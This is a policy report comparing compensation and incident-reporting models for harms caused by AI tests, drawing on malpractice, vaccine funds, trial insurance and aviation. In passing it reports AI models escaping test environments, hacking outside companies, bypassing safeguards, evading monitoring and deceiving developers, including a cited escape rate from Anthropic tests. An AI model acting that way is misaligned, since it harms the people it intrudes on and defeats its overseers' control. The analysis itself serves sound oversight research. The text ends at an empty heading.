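Drivers already have a strong reason to avoid accidents, because they could die in one. Liability adds relatively little to that, which may help explain why no-fault insurance seems to have had only a small effect on road deaths. The staff of an AI laboratory face no physical danger if a model escapes, so the prospect of paying could matter more to them. Their employer also has lawyers who can work out what an escape might cost, whereas many drivers don't know whether their state has no-fault insurance.

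But a rich company may ignore claims that are small compared with its other costs. The dental practice's $60,000 claim, for example, was less than OpenAI spent on three hours of its review of its incidents in early October. Liability will probably influence such a company only if it expects many successful claims or a very large one. A smaller claim would affect a start-up much more, unless the start-up was judgment-proof.

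The workplace evidence carries over best to robot trials. People usually notice when a robot injures them, and an insurer that covers enough trials can learn which precautions prevent injuries. Hacking tests don't give insurers such a steady record, because victims often don't notice the harm. A 20% fall in deaths among millions of workers shows up in national statistics, but a similar improvement among a handful of AI laboratories could easily be mistaken for chance.

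Reputation and regulators can also change how a company tests before any court orders it to pay. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber settled with members of her family within two weeks. By then Arizona had suspended the company's tests, federal investigators were examining its safety practices and newspapers around the world had reported the death. Uber stopped its public road tests for about nine months and resumed them with two employees in each car instead of one. The pressures on Uber came so close together that nobody can tell how much the payment, or the fear of a larger one, contributed to these changes.

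The same problem makes it hard to judge whether liability or insurance has changed how AI laboratories run their tests since 2025. Anthropic's July review and the OpenAI engineer's August statement about slowing research both came before LASST sued OpenAI. The companies may already have been worried about claims, but they also had security failures to fix and reputations to protect. The evidence would be stronger if an insurer offered a laboratory a lower premium for cutting its hacking tests off from the internet, and the laboratory then did so.

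## Who gets paid, how fast and at what cost

Very few people injured by careless medical treatment in the United States make a claim, and those who do typically wait years for an answer. No-fault funds can do much better than this, though some do worse. The US government runs two funds for vaccine injuries. In the year to September 2025, one compensated about 80% of the people whose claims it decided, while the other has found fewer than 2% eligible since it opened. There is less evidence about insurance for clinical trials, because insurers seldom publish what they pay injured participants.

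A scheme can pay nearly everyone who applies and still miss most of the people it was meant to help, so it matters whether the percentage paid is of claimants or of everyone who was injured.

### Malpractice claims in the United States

The Harvard Medical Practice Study is the best-known attempt to count injured people who never claim. Doctors reviewed about 30,000 records of 1984 hospital stays in New York, and researchers then looked for matching malpractice claims. Negligence had injured 280 of the patients, and eight of them had claimed. After adjusting the sample to represent the whole state, the researchers estimated that about 1.5% of patients injured by negligence had claimed. Many of the injuries healed quickly, so some patients had little reason to sue. Others probably never learned of the mistake.

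Most of the claims the researchers found came from patients whose records showed no negligent injury. By 1995, 46 cases had closed. Patients received money in 5 of the 9 where reviewers had found negligence, and in 10 of the 24 where reviewers had found no injury from treatment. With so few cases, chance could explain much of that pattern.

A larger study found that the system was better at sorting good claims from bad ones. In the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2006, David Studdert and colleagues reported having doctors review 1,452 closed claims from five insurers. Patients received money in 73% of the claims where an error had caused an injury, and in 28% of those with an injury but no error. Overall, 56% of claims led to a payment. Victims who claim therefore have a fair chance of being paid, but hardly any of the New York patients claimed.

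Claims took an average of five years from injury to resolution, and a third took six years or more. For every dollar of compensation, lawyers and other litigation expenses cost 54 cents. About 35 cents of that went to the patient's own lawyer and came out of the compensation, while the other 19 cents paid for the defence. The patient therefore kept about 65 cents of every $1.19 spent, and litigation consumed 45% of the total.

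Defending a claim cost about $52,000 on average. That is a small part of the total cost of a serious brain injury claim, but nearly as much as the dental practice's entire $60,000 loss in the earlier example.

### Jurors who blame the AI

Victims who reach a jury may lose money if the jurors blame the AI, because an AI system can't pay compensation. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how people reassign that blame when they can't assign it to the AI. They recruited 199 Americans online and gave each two of four invented cases. In one, an AI system deleted a business's data, and in another, fraudsters used a cloned voice to fake a kidnapping. Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI system. The researchers then told them that the law can't hold an AI system at fault, and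 asked them to divide it again among the other three.

Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks on both cases, 69 (36%) put some of the blame on the AI. Participants had assigned the AI some blame in 97 verdicts, and in 71 of these (73%) the victim or the user received more blame once the AI was excluded. Some of this increase is arithmetic, since removing one party from a total of 100% raises everyone else's share. After the researchers adjusted for this, the victim or the user still received extra blame in 26 of 95 verdicts (27%). The victim's share rose in 40 verdicts before the adjustment and in 13 after it.

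Excluding the AI when dividing blame can reduce a victim's compensation, as one mock juror's answers illustrate. The juror first gave the victim 10% of the blame, the company 40%, the user 35% and the AI 15%. With the AI excluded, the victim's share rose to 25% and the company's fell to 30%. If the loss were $100,000 and the court reduced compensation by the victim's share of the fault, the victim would get $75,000 instead of $90,000.

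In the last round, participants saw how their percentages would convert into money. Some worked under rules that deny the victim any compensation once her share of the fault reaches a threshold. Nguyen and colleagues found that participants rarely changed their answers enough to cross that threshold.

All participants learned that the AI couldn't be at fault before they divided the blame again, so there was no comparison group to show how many would have changed their answers anyway. Unlike the participants, real jurors hear evidence and argue with one another. The invented cases also included a victim and a user who could plausibly share the blame, whereas a pedestrian standing on a pavement has usually done nothing wrong, and a test that harms her may have no user apart from the tester. The finding is more worrying when the victim is a hacked company that had left a weak password in place.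 Jurors could still think the AI acted on its own, even though California's AB 316 stops the tester from arguing it.

### The US vaccine injury programme

The National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, run by the federal Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), had decided 26,670 petitions by 1 August 2026 and compensated 13,310 of them, just under half (HRSA, *Data & Statistics*, 2026). In the year to September 2025, it compensated 1,049 of the 1,307 petitions it decided, or 80%.

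The success rate used to be much lower, partly because the programme dismissed thousands of claims that vaccines had caused autism. Most of those dismissals came in 2011 and 2012. If those two years are excluded, the programme compensated 49% of the petitions it decided in the decade to 2015. In the next decade it compensated 77%, according to KFF's *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026). KFF, a health policy research organisation, thinks part of the rise may be due to the growth of the injury table, which spares claimants from having to prove the cause. The table has included shoulder injuries from vaccination since 2017.

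The government also settles many claims without accepting that a vaccine was responsible. HRSA says such settlements account for about 60% of all compensation awarded. This gets money to people whose cases are uncertain but leaves the cause of the injury unresolved.

The law sets the programme a target of 240 days, but petitions take two to three years on average. They used to take longer. The Congressional Research Service's *Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* (2026) cites a 2014 audit in which petitions filed since 1999 had taken an average of five and a half years, or three and a half without the autism cases. Part of the delay comes from Congress's limit on the number of special masters, the officials who decide the cases. The law allows only eight, and they had more than 3,400 petitions waiting in September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury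 Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026).

Awards have no overall cap, but compensation for pain and suffering is limited to $250,000 (HRSA, 2025). The award for a death is also $250,000, about four years' pay for someone who earned $60,000 a year.

Petitioners still use lawyers even though they do not have to prove fault. Legal fees make up about 11% of what the programme has paid out since 1988, but 31% in the year to September 2025. The average award fell from $862,000 in 2011 to about $138,000 in 2025, but each case still needs medical records, experts and legal argument. Petitioners keep their whole award because the programme pays the lawyers separately and forbids them to take a share.

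The government also pays for its own lawyers, medical reviewers and tribunal. KFF reports that the programme's trust fund had expenses of $314 million in 2025 and received $63 million in refunds, a net cost of about $251 million. Petitioners received $143 million, so roughly 43% of the net cost went on lawyers and administration, almost as much as in the malpractice claims that Studdert studied. The malpractice share would be a little higher if his figure included insurers' general running costs. Even so, a fund that lets the two sides dispute causation through lawyers may save much less than its supporters expect.

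### Why the pandemic fund pays so few people

The Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program covers vaccines, drugs and devices used in a declared health emergency, including Covid-19 vaccines. People injured by these products generally can't sue the manufacturer, so for most of them the fund is the only possible source of compensation. By 1 June 2026 the fund had decided 8,004 claims and found 149 eligible, or 1.9%, according to HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026). It had paid 90 of those claims. Another 14 claimants had no losses that the fund covers, and 45 were waiting for HRSA to decide the amount.

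KFF found that 74% of the fund's payments were below $10,000, although one exceeded $5 million. The fund pays nothing for pain and suffering, and claimants are expected to try their health insurance first.

HRSA denied 3,081 claims because the claimant hadn't sent in the required medical records and 2,673 because the claim was late, which together make up 73% of all denials. The pandemic fund gives claimants one year from the day they receive the product, whereas the older programme allows three years from the first symptom, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Compensation for COVID-19 Vaccine Injuries* (2025). Someone whose symptoms begin ten months after a Covid vaccination therefore has two months to claim from the pandemic fund. Unlike that fund, the older programme also pays for a lawyer, who can collect the records and keep track of the deadline.

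Paperwork is only part of the explanation. HRSA accepted 149 of the 1,831 claims that it either accepted or rejected for lack of proof, or about 8%. Under the older programme, claimants need only show that the vaccine more likely than not caused the injury, and the programme's table often settles the question. The pandemic fund has no table for Covid products, and claimants must provide "compelling, reliable, valid, medical and scientific evidence" that the product directly caused a serious injury. Such evidence is hard to provide when researchers have barely begun to study a new product's side effects.

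Claimants also have little chance of correcting a mistake. They can ask a panel of outside reviewers to reconsider a decision, but they can't go to court. By July 2024 the panels had considered 392 requests and reversed three decisions, according to *Medical Countermeasures Injury Compensation*, a report by GAO, which audits the federal government for Congress. The report also found that claims needing a medical review took 24 months on average. The fund had four staff when the pandemic began, and then received more than 13,000 Covid claims.

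By June 2024, the fund had grown to about 30 staff and had paid a total of roughly $419,000 for Covid injuries. A year's wages for those staff would have cost several times as much.

Better rules would not have raised the pandemic fund's success rate to 80%, because the two programmes receive different kinds of claim. Many petitions to the older programme concern injuries that doctors already understand, such as shoulder injuries. A fund for AI tests would start much as the pandemic fund did, with a new technology, no table of injuries and little idea of how many claims to expect. If its founders copied the one-year deadline and the high standard of proof, they could expect similar results.

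### Political pressure on the vaccine programme since 2025

The older programme may change. In 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, accused it of inefficiency, favouritism and corruption without giving evidence, and promised to overhaul it. He has since dismissed four of the nine members of its advisory commission, according to a Washington Examiner opinion article, *RFK Jr.’s vaccine crusade put critical program and public health in danger*. The commission reviews proposed changes to the injury table.

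George Washington University's *Public Health Law and Policy Experts Urge Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr* (2026) reports that in May 2026 a group of legal scholars urged Kennedy to reject a petition to add hundreds of injuries to the table. They argued that the evidence fell far short of justifying the additions. A longer table would help some claimants, but it could also exhaust the trust fund, which held $4.66 billion in September 2025. Adding a common condition such as autism, which researchers have not linked to vaccines, could do so, since 10,000 awards of $500,000 would total $5 billion.

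The government has also tried to change which vaccines it recommends for children. A federal court put the new schedule on hold on 16 March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CDC's Updated Childhood Vaccine Schedule*. Such decisions can affect who is able to claim, because the programme adds a new vaccine only after the government recommends it for routine use in children or pregnant women.

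Some claimants are using their right to leave the programme if it has not decided their claim within 240 days. The Congressional Research Service describes one lawyer who had filed and withdrawn about 320 petitions so that clients could sue Merck, the maker of the HPV vaccine Gardasil. A fund for AI tests that let victims leave after a delay would need enough staff to decide their claims within that time.

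### New Zealand's accident scheme

Patients don't need a lawyer to apply to New Zealand's public accident scheme. The Accident Compensation Corporation, which runs the scheme, generally has at most nine months to decide a claim for an injury caused by medical treatment. If it misses the deadline, the law treats the claim as accepted. American claimants whose decisions are late can only withdraw their claims and start again.

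The scheme pays 80% of lost earnings and helps with the cost of treatment. It pays nothing for pain and suffering, though people with lasting impairments can receive a lump sum. Marie Bismark and Ron Paterson, writing in *Health Affairs* in 2006, put its administrative costs at about 10% of spending, compared with 50–60% for malpractice systems elsewhere. The 10% figure is for the whole scheme, including many sprains and falls whose cause nobody disputes. Deciding whether treatment injured someone who was already ill takes more work.

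Most injured patients did not claim, even though they no longer had to sue. Peter Davis and colleagues compared hospital records from one region in the 1990s with claims to the scheme. For every successful claim, they found about 30 injuries that might have qualified. The rules were stricter then, and many of the injuries were probably minor. But patients who don't realise that their treatment harmed them will neither sue nor apply to a fund.

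### What clinical trial insurance has paid

Mandatory insurance for drug trials should offer the closest comparison with insurance for AI tests, but few figures on claims are public. In its 2012 proposal for a new Clinical Trials Regulation, the European Commission reported that insurance fees for companies running trials had risen by 800% since the previous EU law, which made insurance or an equivalent guarantee compulsory, took effect. The Commission found no evidence that injuries had become more common or more serious, and there was no sign that participants were receiving more compensation.

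The Commission didn't publish matching totals for premiums and payouts, so readers can't calculate from its report what share of premiums reached injured participants. Insurers may also have been charging for the risk of a rare disaster that hadn't yet happened. The Commission preferred a non-profit compensation scheme in each country, but the final regulation let governments keep using private insurance.

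Public funds can also collect far more than they pay out. In 2025, the US vaccine trust fund received $131 million in tax and $169 million in interest. The interest alone exceeded the $143 million it paid to petitioners. A surplus in a public fund remains available for later victims, whereas an insurer can keep its surplus as profit.

In a rare disaster in London in 2006, six healthy volunteers suffered organ failure within hours of taking TGN1412, an experimental drug from the small German company TeGenero. TeGenero had £2 million of insurance, or about £333,000 for each man, and became insolvent within months. Several of the men later reached settlements with Parexel, the much larger company that had carried out the trial. The insurance guaranteed the men some money, but their chances of getting more depended on finding a second company that could pay.

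The United States has no general requirement to compensate people injured in clinical trials. For research that carries more than minimal risk, federal rules require the consent form to say whether any compensation or treatment is available, but they allow it to say that none is. Some institutions pay voluntarily, including the University of Washington, which has a no-fault programme. Participants elsewhere may have to rely on their health insurance or prove negligence. The form at least lets participants find out before they sign whether they could be compensated or treated, but it doesn't help third parties who never see it.

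### The payment records compared

The table gives the main figures. In its first results column, some figures are shares of injured people and others are shares of claimants, because few schemes publish both.

| Scheme | Who gets paid | Time taken | Losses covered | Share of spending on lawyers and administration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US malpractice claims | About 1.5% of negligently injured patients claimed (1984); 56% of claims paid (1984–2004) | 5 years from injury | Full loss in principle, less about 35% for the patient's lawyer | About 45% (1984–2004) |
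| US vaccine programme | 50% of decided petitions (1988–2026); 80% in 2025 | 2–3 years (2026) | Medical costs and wages, with pain and suffering capped at $250,000 | About 43% (2025) |
| US pandemic fund | 1.9% of decided claims found eligible (2010–2026) | 2 years for a claim needing medical review (2024) | Medical costs, some lost wages and a death benefit | No public total |
| New Zealand, treatment injuries | About one successful claim per 30 possible ones (1990s) | Up to 9 months for a decision | 80% of earnings and help with treatment costs | About 10% for the whole scheme (2006) |
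| EU clinical trial insurance | No public total | No public total | Varies by country | No public total, but fees rose by 800% under the previous law (2012) |

Nobody has published payment records for strict liability backed by insurance, so there is less evidence on how it pays than there is for the other models. Its supporters can argue from theory that it would pay more victims than fault-based liability, but the clinical trial figures don't show whether they are right.

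### A pedestrian, a patient and a hacked company

A pedestrian hit by a delivery robot knows she is hurt and usually knows what hit her, so the 1.5% claiming rate from New York's hospitals is a poor guide to how likely she is to claim. A more relevant survey, published by the research organisation RAND in 1991, found that only about one in ten Americans injured in accidents made a liability claim, but more than four in ten of those hurt in motor accidents did.

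Serious and well-publicised injuries can bring payment quickly. In October 2023 a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian along a street in San Francisco after another car had struck her. By May 2024, according to Bloomberg, Cruise had agreed to pay her between $8 million and $12 million. Uber settled with Elaine Herzberg's relatives even faster. A woman with a broken wrist can't count on such publicity, and a lawyer may not want a $30,000 case that could take years. For her, a fund's main advantage would be a quick decision without a lawyer. New Zealand's time limit for decisions would help her more than a tribunal like the American one.

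The malpractice figures apply best to a patient whose treatment is delayed because an AI system on trial in a hospital ranks her case as minor. Like the patients in New York, she was already ill and may never suspect that anything but her illness made her worse, so she would be unlikely to contact a fund or an insurer. The hospital would have to compare the system's rankings with patients' later outcomes and contact those the system had harmed. A supervised trial keeps a list of the cases the system handled, so its supervisor could require this check before the trial closed.

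Most of these figures don't apply to a company hacked by an escaped model. The vaccine, pandemic and accident schemes pay for injuries to people, not for investigators' fees or stolen files. The 80% success rate in the vaccine programme depends on its injury table, and a fund for hacking tests would start without one. New Zealand's 10% administrative cost depends on a vast number of simple claims, while a fund for AI laboratories might receive a few hundred difficult ones a year.

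A deadline like the pandemic fund's could still prevent such a company from claiming. OpenAI took 83 days to tell Services Australia about the Medicare breach, and Anthropic's first search missed an incident from January 2026. If victims had only a year from the intrusion to claim, a tester's delay could use up much or all of that time. Starting the deadline when the victim receives notice would avoid this and give the tester a reason to send the notice sooner.

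## What each model reveals about incidents

Changing who pays for harm does little by itself to produce good records of what happened. Lawsuits can force a company to hand over documents, but fear of lawsuits also stops some companies from writing them. No-fault funds collect claims, which seldom explain an accident, and cyber insurers have learned little from the break-ins they pay for. Legal duties to report incidents, combined with protection for the people who report them, have produced fuller records. These measures can be used with any compensation model.

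### What a safety researcher needs

To prevent another escape, a researcher needs the activity records, which list the model's actions in order and often include its reasoning. Hugging Face's chief executive asked OpenAI for these records. The researcher also needs to know the test conditions, such as which safeguards the tester had switched off and whether the model could complete its task without breaking the rules.

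Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios that Anthropic found Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs in one set of tests. Anthropic had designed those tests so that the model could complete the task only by escaping, so the figure is weak evidence of how often the model would try to escape during ordinary work.

Near misses are useful too, because they are far more common than harmful incidents. Mills reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in September. Models had bypassed safeguards, escaped test environments, hijacked websites and tried to get around monitoring. Some of the attempts failed, some came from tests meant to provoke misbehaviour, and most were not known to have harmed anyone.

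To judge whether 20,000 incidents is a lot, a researcher would need to know the total number of test runs, which nobody has published. Sources told Mills that companies like Anthropic carry out hundreds of thousands of runs or more. The incident rate would be 5% if there were 400,000 runs, but 0.5% if there were 4 million.

Compensation rules can't supply most of this information, because claims arise only when someone is harmed. An escape attempt that fails harms nobody, so it leads to no lawsuit, insurance claim or application to a fund.

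Public databases don't provide the missing information either. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that collects news reports of AI incidents. Its entry on Anthropic's break-ins, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul*, consists of a short AI-generated summary, category labels and links to articles. The entry would help someone count incidents but not work out how the models got in.

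### What hospitals learn from lawsuits

Many doctors and legal scholars believe that malpractice lawsuits encourage hospitals to hide mistakes. Hyman and Silver call this view the conventional wisdom in *The Poor State of Health Care Quality in the U.S.* To test it, the law professor Joanna Schwartz surveyed hospital risk managers, who handle legal claims and insurance, for *A Dose of Reality for Medical Malpractice Reform* (2013). She received 413 replies and also interviewed 35 people responsible for risk and patient safety.

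More than 95% of the hospitals in one study used information from lawsuits to make care safer. Much of it came from discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath. Of the survey respondents, 72% said they often or sometimes learned something new and useful about safety from discovery.

Lawsuits are especially good at exposing mistakes that take years to show. One interviewee described a patient whose X-ray the hospital had read as normal. He came back three years later with lung cancer, and until then nobody at the hospital had reason to file a report. Schwartz also cites a comparison of five sources of information at one hospital, in which errors in diagnosis and treatment made up almost a quarter of the malpractice claims but only 1.1% of the incidents that staff reported. An AI model that copies files without anyone noticing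 causes similarly delayed harm.

A lawsuit can also bring in outside experts. At one hospital, internal reviewers decided that a woman's death from bleeding in childbirth was unfortunate but not malpractice. After her family sued, the hospital's insurer asked three or four outside experts to review the case, and all of them criticised the care. The insurer's vice president of claims used their findings to press the hospital's chief medical officer for changes in obstetric care and stricter internal reviews.

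These findings are self-reported, and only about 8% of the risk managers Schwartz contacted replied. Those who found lawsuits useful may have been more willing to reply. Her interviewees also agreed that lawsuits arrive late and cover few harmed patients, so none of them treated lawsuits as the best source.

Doctors and nurses leave many errors unreported, but the studies Schwartz reviewed found no meaningful link between underreporting and the threat of litigation. Staff gave other reasons, including fear of punishment, lack of time and doubt that reporting would change anything.

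### Why companies avoid writing reports after a break-in

Research on cybersecurity suggests the opposite. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods conducted 69 interviews with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others between 2020 and 2022 to learn how companies investigate a break-in when they think someone might sue them over it.

American law lets parties to a lawsuit withhold confidential communications with their lawyers and documents prepared for the lawsuit. Companies that have been hacked therefore often have a lawyer hire and direct the investigators, hoping that this legal privilege will cover the findings. In 2020, however, a court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over its investigators' report. After that, many lawyers decided it was safest not to have a report written.

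Of the 23 lawyers who discussed whether investigators should write a final report, none always encouraged it and about half usually told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because "we would have to document all the screw ups". Several lawyers were least likely to want a report when the company's security had been very poor or a lawsuit was likely, so the incidents from which other companies could learn the most are the least well documented.

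The same caution affects the investigation. Some lawyers tell investigators not to recommend improvements, and many share the findings with only a few senior people. Technical staff may have to leave a call once they have answered questions about their own systems, so they never learn what caused the break-in, even though they are responsible for preventing another.

Interviews can't show how common these habits are. Because most break-ins never reach court, Schwarcz and colleagues also suspect that some lawyers exaggerate the risk of a lawsuit to stay in charge through privilege.

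Hospitals probably behave differently partly because other rules make them investigate. The main US hospital accreditor requires a detailed analysis of every serious unexpected injury, and many laws prevent patients from using a hospital's internal safety reviews in court. Most of the hacked companies had no equivalent duty and, if they did investigate, couldn't be sure their findings would be kept out of court.

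An AI tester is closer to the hacked company, but its systems can automatically record evidence of what a model did. Privilege does not protect facts just because a lawyer has seen them, so a court could order OpenAI to produce an activity log even if its lawyers had told staff not to write an analysis. However, the log wouldn't show why a manager let a test continue, and a company worried about lawsuits could keep its logs for only a few weeks.

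OpenAI has disclosed information despite the risk of lawsuits. It published a technical report and let METR investigate soon after state attorneys general told it to preserve evidence. But OpenAI chose what to publish, and California's attorney general complains that his subpoenas produced little additional information.

Even when discovery produces the relevant documents, researchers may never see them. Judges often let companies keep sensitive documents confidential during a case, and settlements often require both sides to stay silent. A lawsuit over a hacking test could give the victim's lawyers thousands of pages that the public never sees.

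Strict liability gives testers one less reason to avoid written records. Suppose a tester's internal report shows that staff ignored an alarm before a model broke into the dental practice. Under fault-based liability, that record could be the evidence the practice needs to win $60,000 instead of nothing. Under strict liability, the tester owes $60,000 whether or not the report mentions the alarm, as long as the practice can show whose model it was. The tester would still have a reason not to disclose an intrusion the practice hadn't noticed.

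### Whether people speak more freely when nobody is blamed

Supporters of no-fault funds expect people to be more open once an admission no longer leads to a lawsuit. New Zealand, where patients have had no-fault cover since 1974, should be a good place to check this. Its public accident scheme has built a national database of treatment injuries and must by law warn the responsible authority if claims point to a danger to the public.

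The database has been useful. In 2015 the scheme published an analysis of nine years of claims involving surgical mesh, an implant that had caused some patients lasting pain. A private insurer might not have published those figures. But the data didn't lead to a quick response. New Zealand's regulator restricted some mesh products only in late 2017, after Australia's regulator had acted.

Claims rose after New Zealand stopped requiring proof of medical error in 2005, but the same reform made more injuries eligible, so claims would probably have risen even if doctors had not become more willing to help patients claim. Doctors there still have reasons to stay silent, because patients can complain to a commissioner and a tribunal can discipline doctors.

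Denmark is a better case for separating the effects of payment and reporting rules, because it introduced them at different times. Hospital patients have been able to claim compensation without proving negligence since 1992. In 2004, a new law required hospital staff to report errors and near misses to a national system, and forbade employers and authorities to punish them for what they reported. Staff sent in more than 5,000 reports in the first year. Easier compensation alone had not produced such reports nationally in the previous twelve years. The law introduced the duty and the protection together, so we can't tell from Denmark which mattered more.

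The University of Michigan's hospitals encouraged openness while keeping fault as the basis for compensation. Since 2001 they have investigated injuries, told patients what they found, and offered compensation when they decided the care had been poor. They defend cases when they think the care was reasonable. Allen Kachalia and colleagues reported in 2010 that new lawsuits had fallen from about 2.1 to 0.75 for every 100,000 patient visits, and that claims were closing faster.

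Malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan, so the programme may not explain all of the improvement. The study measured claims and costs, not how much staff reported. It does show that a hospital can admit mistakes under fault-based liability without being overwhelmed by lawsuits. Michigan's hospitals insure themselves, so the organisation that pays can also fix the problem. A large AI developer that pays its own claims would be in much the same position.

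### Aviation's confidential reports

In December 1974 a TWA crew approaching Washington misunderstood their instructions, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same instructions and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's.

The crash helped persuade the US government to set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send in accounts of mistakes and near misses. NASA runs the system because pilots did not trust the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which could suspend their licences. NASA removes identifying details before adding a report to a public database. The system has received more than two million reports.

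Pilots also gain some protection by reporting. If a pilot unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within 10 days, the FAA generally waives the fine or suspension, unless the violation involved a crime or an accident or the pilot had committed another violation in the previous five years. The FAA can still investigate using evidence from other sources.

Pilots reported mistakes openly because a trusted body kept their names secret and they had a limited promise that honest mistakes would not be punished. They also have an unusually strong interest in safety, since they are on the plane. This openness did not depend on no-fault compensation, as injured passengers can still sue airlines.

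Because reporting is voluntary, a rise in reports about one airport may mean that the airport has become more dangerous or just that more pilots are reporting. Similar reports about AI tests would be more useful for discovering new ways that models escape than for measuring how often they escape.

Copying the system for AI would require a different kind of protection, because engineers have no licence to lose but might fear being fired or breaking a confidentiality agreement. Removing names would also work less well, because so few companies build the most advanced models that other engineers might easily guess which one a report described.

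### What insurers learn and what they keep

Insurers see claims from many companies, so they should be able to spot patterns that no single company can. Anaesthetists in the United States benefited from this after their professional society persuaded insurers in the 1980s to let its reviewers read closed malpractice files. Schwartz recounts that the first 900 files included 14 patients whose hearts had stopped suddenly. Such cases were too rare for anaesthetists to have recognised the problem from their own patients.

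Cyber insurance has revealed less about incidents. Insurers pay for a large part of the investigation after a breach, yet Schwarcz and colleagues found that insurers almost never receive anything in writing from the investigators. Lawyers usually brief them by phone. One insurance broker described lawyers who showed slides but refused to let insurers keep copies or take photographs. An insurer said the facts got jumbled on the way from the investigator to the insurer.

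Insurers have mostly accepted this out of self-interest. They also pay if somebody sues the hacked company, so a written report that helped a claimant could cost them money. An insurer that demanded more information might lose customers to one that didn't. Some insurers admitted they wouldn't know what to do with a technical report. When ransomware losses jumped in 2020, one underwriter redesigned their insurer's pricing from personal understanding, "not from real data".

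This makes compulsory insurance less likely to produce the missing loss data for AI tests, because insurers would have the same reasons not to ask. Any data they did collect would help them set better prices than their rivals, so they would have little reason to publish it. A mutual insurer owned by AI developers could review incidents among its members, but outsiders would learn only what the members agreed to release.

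A government that makes insurance compulsory can change this by making disclosure a term of the required policy. Every tester would then have to give its insurer the same records, so no insurer would lose customers by asking for them. The government could also require insurers to pass those records to a public body. Without these requirements, researchers might learn very little from mandatory trial insurance, even if it compensates victims well.

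### Duties to report, whoever pays

Governments already have some power to demand reports directly. The table shows the main rules that could apply to AI tests.

| Rule | What a company must report | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, real-world tests of high-risk systems | Deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | In force since August 2026 |
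| EU AI Act, most advanced general-purpose models | Serious incidents and possible fixes | Without undue delay | In force since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents", mostly involving death, injury or catastrophe | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Serious safety incidents, defined much as in California | 72 hours | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
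| US order on automated vehicles | Crashes on public roads | 5 days for the most serious | Issued in 2021, revised in 2025 |
| US Super Intelligence Force | Any incident involving a company's models | Immediately | A public demand with no stated penalty |

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act creates a duty to report incidents involving ordinary high-risk systems, but it will have little effect until the high-risk requirements start in December 2027. Article 60 already applies the same duty to real-world tests, and also requires the tester to reduce the danger immediately or suspend the test. However, like the Act's other rules on real-world tests, Article 60 does not cover hacking tests such as those of 2026.

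The reporting duty for general-purpose models is more promising. A voluntary code that OpenAI and Anthropic have signed gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. It is less clear whether the duty covers a model that has never been on the market, such as one of the models in the Hugging Face intrusion. Risto Uuk told Jahangir that the Commission began sending AI companies requests for information about three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were reportedly among the recipients, but the answers go to regulators, not researchers.

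State officials said the Hugging Face intrusion, the most prominent incident of the year, did not meet the reporting threshold of California's SB 53, Pho reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). The law covers a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. A company whose model steals data from a dental practice would probably not have to report it.

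OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California in August to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). On 18 November the state recommended expanding incident reporting and requiring independent safety checks during training as well as after release (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Legislators would have to turn these recommendations into law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the think tank Carnegie Endowment, describes SB 53 as a way of generating evidence for later policies and says California still needs to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

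New York's law will give companies less time to report incidents, but its similar definition could leave the same gap. Illinois has also passed a law that includes incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A lower reporting threshold would help more than a shorter deadline, because no deadline applies to incidents the law leaves out.

The federal task force's demand has no such threshold, but its legal force is doubtful. According to Eastland, the task force issued its statement after Anthropic disclosed a breach, and warned that it would not tolerate late notification. A company deciding whether to report a minor intrusion can't tell from the statement what would happen if it didn't report.

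### What car crash reports can teach

Automated vehicles have the longest record of compulsory reporting. The US road safety regulator has ordered companies to report crashes regardless of fault and has published the reports, so researchers can study crashes that never led to a claim. But companies don't have to report how far their cars drive, so researchers can't calculate crash rates from the reports. Companies can also ask the regulator to keep their descriptions of a crash confidential, and Tesla has often done so.

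When California began to regulate driverless car tests in 2014, it required testers to report collisions within 10 days. They also had to report each year how many miles they had driven and how often a human had taken over because the technology failed or safety required it. These takeovers are a kind of near miss, and the mileage lets researchers calculate how often they happen. But companies interpreted the rule differently, so a careful company that took over early could look worse than a careless one. An AI regulator that asked for escape attempts per 1,000 test runs would need to define both an attempt and a run.

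A company can also leave the most important fact out of its report. After a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023, the company's first written reports to the federal regulator didn't mention the dragging, although Cruise had video of it. Cruise later paid a $1.5 million civil penalty and a $500,000 criminal fine. The authorities could prove the omission because the car had recorded the accident. If companies had to report incidents in AI tests, they would also need to keep logs, and somebody would need the power to check the reports against them.

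### Making payment depend on records

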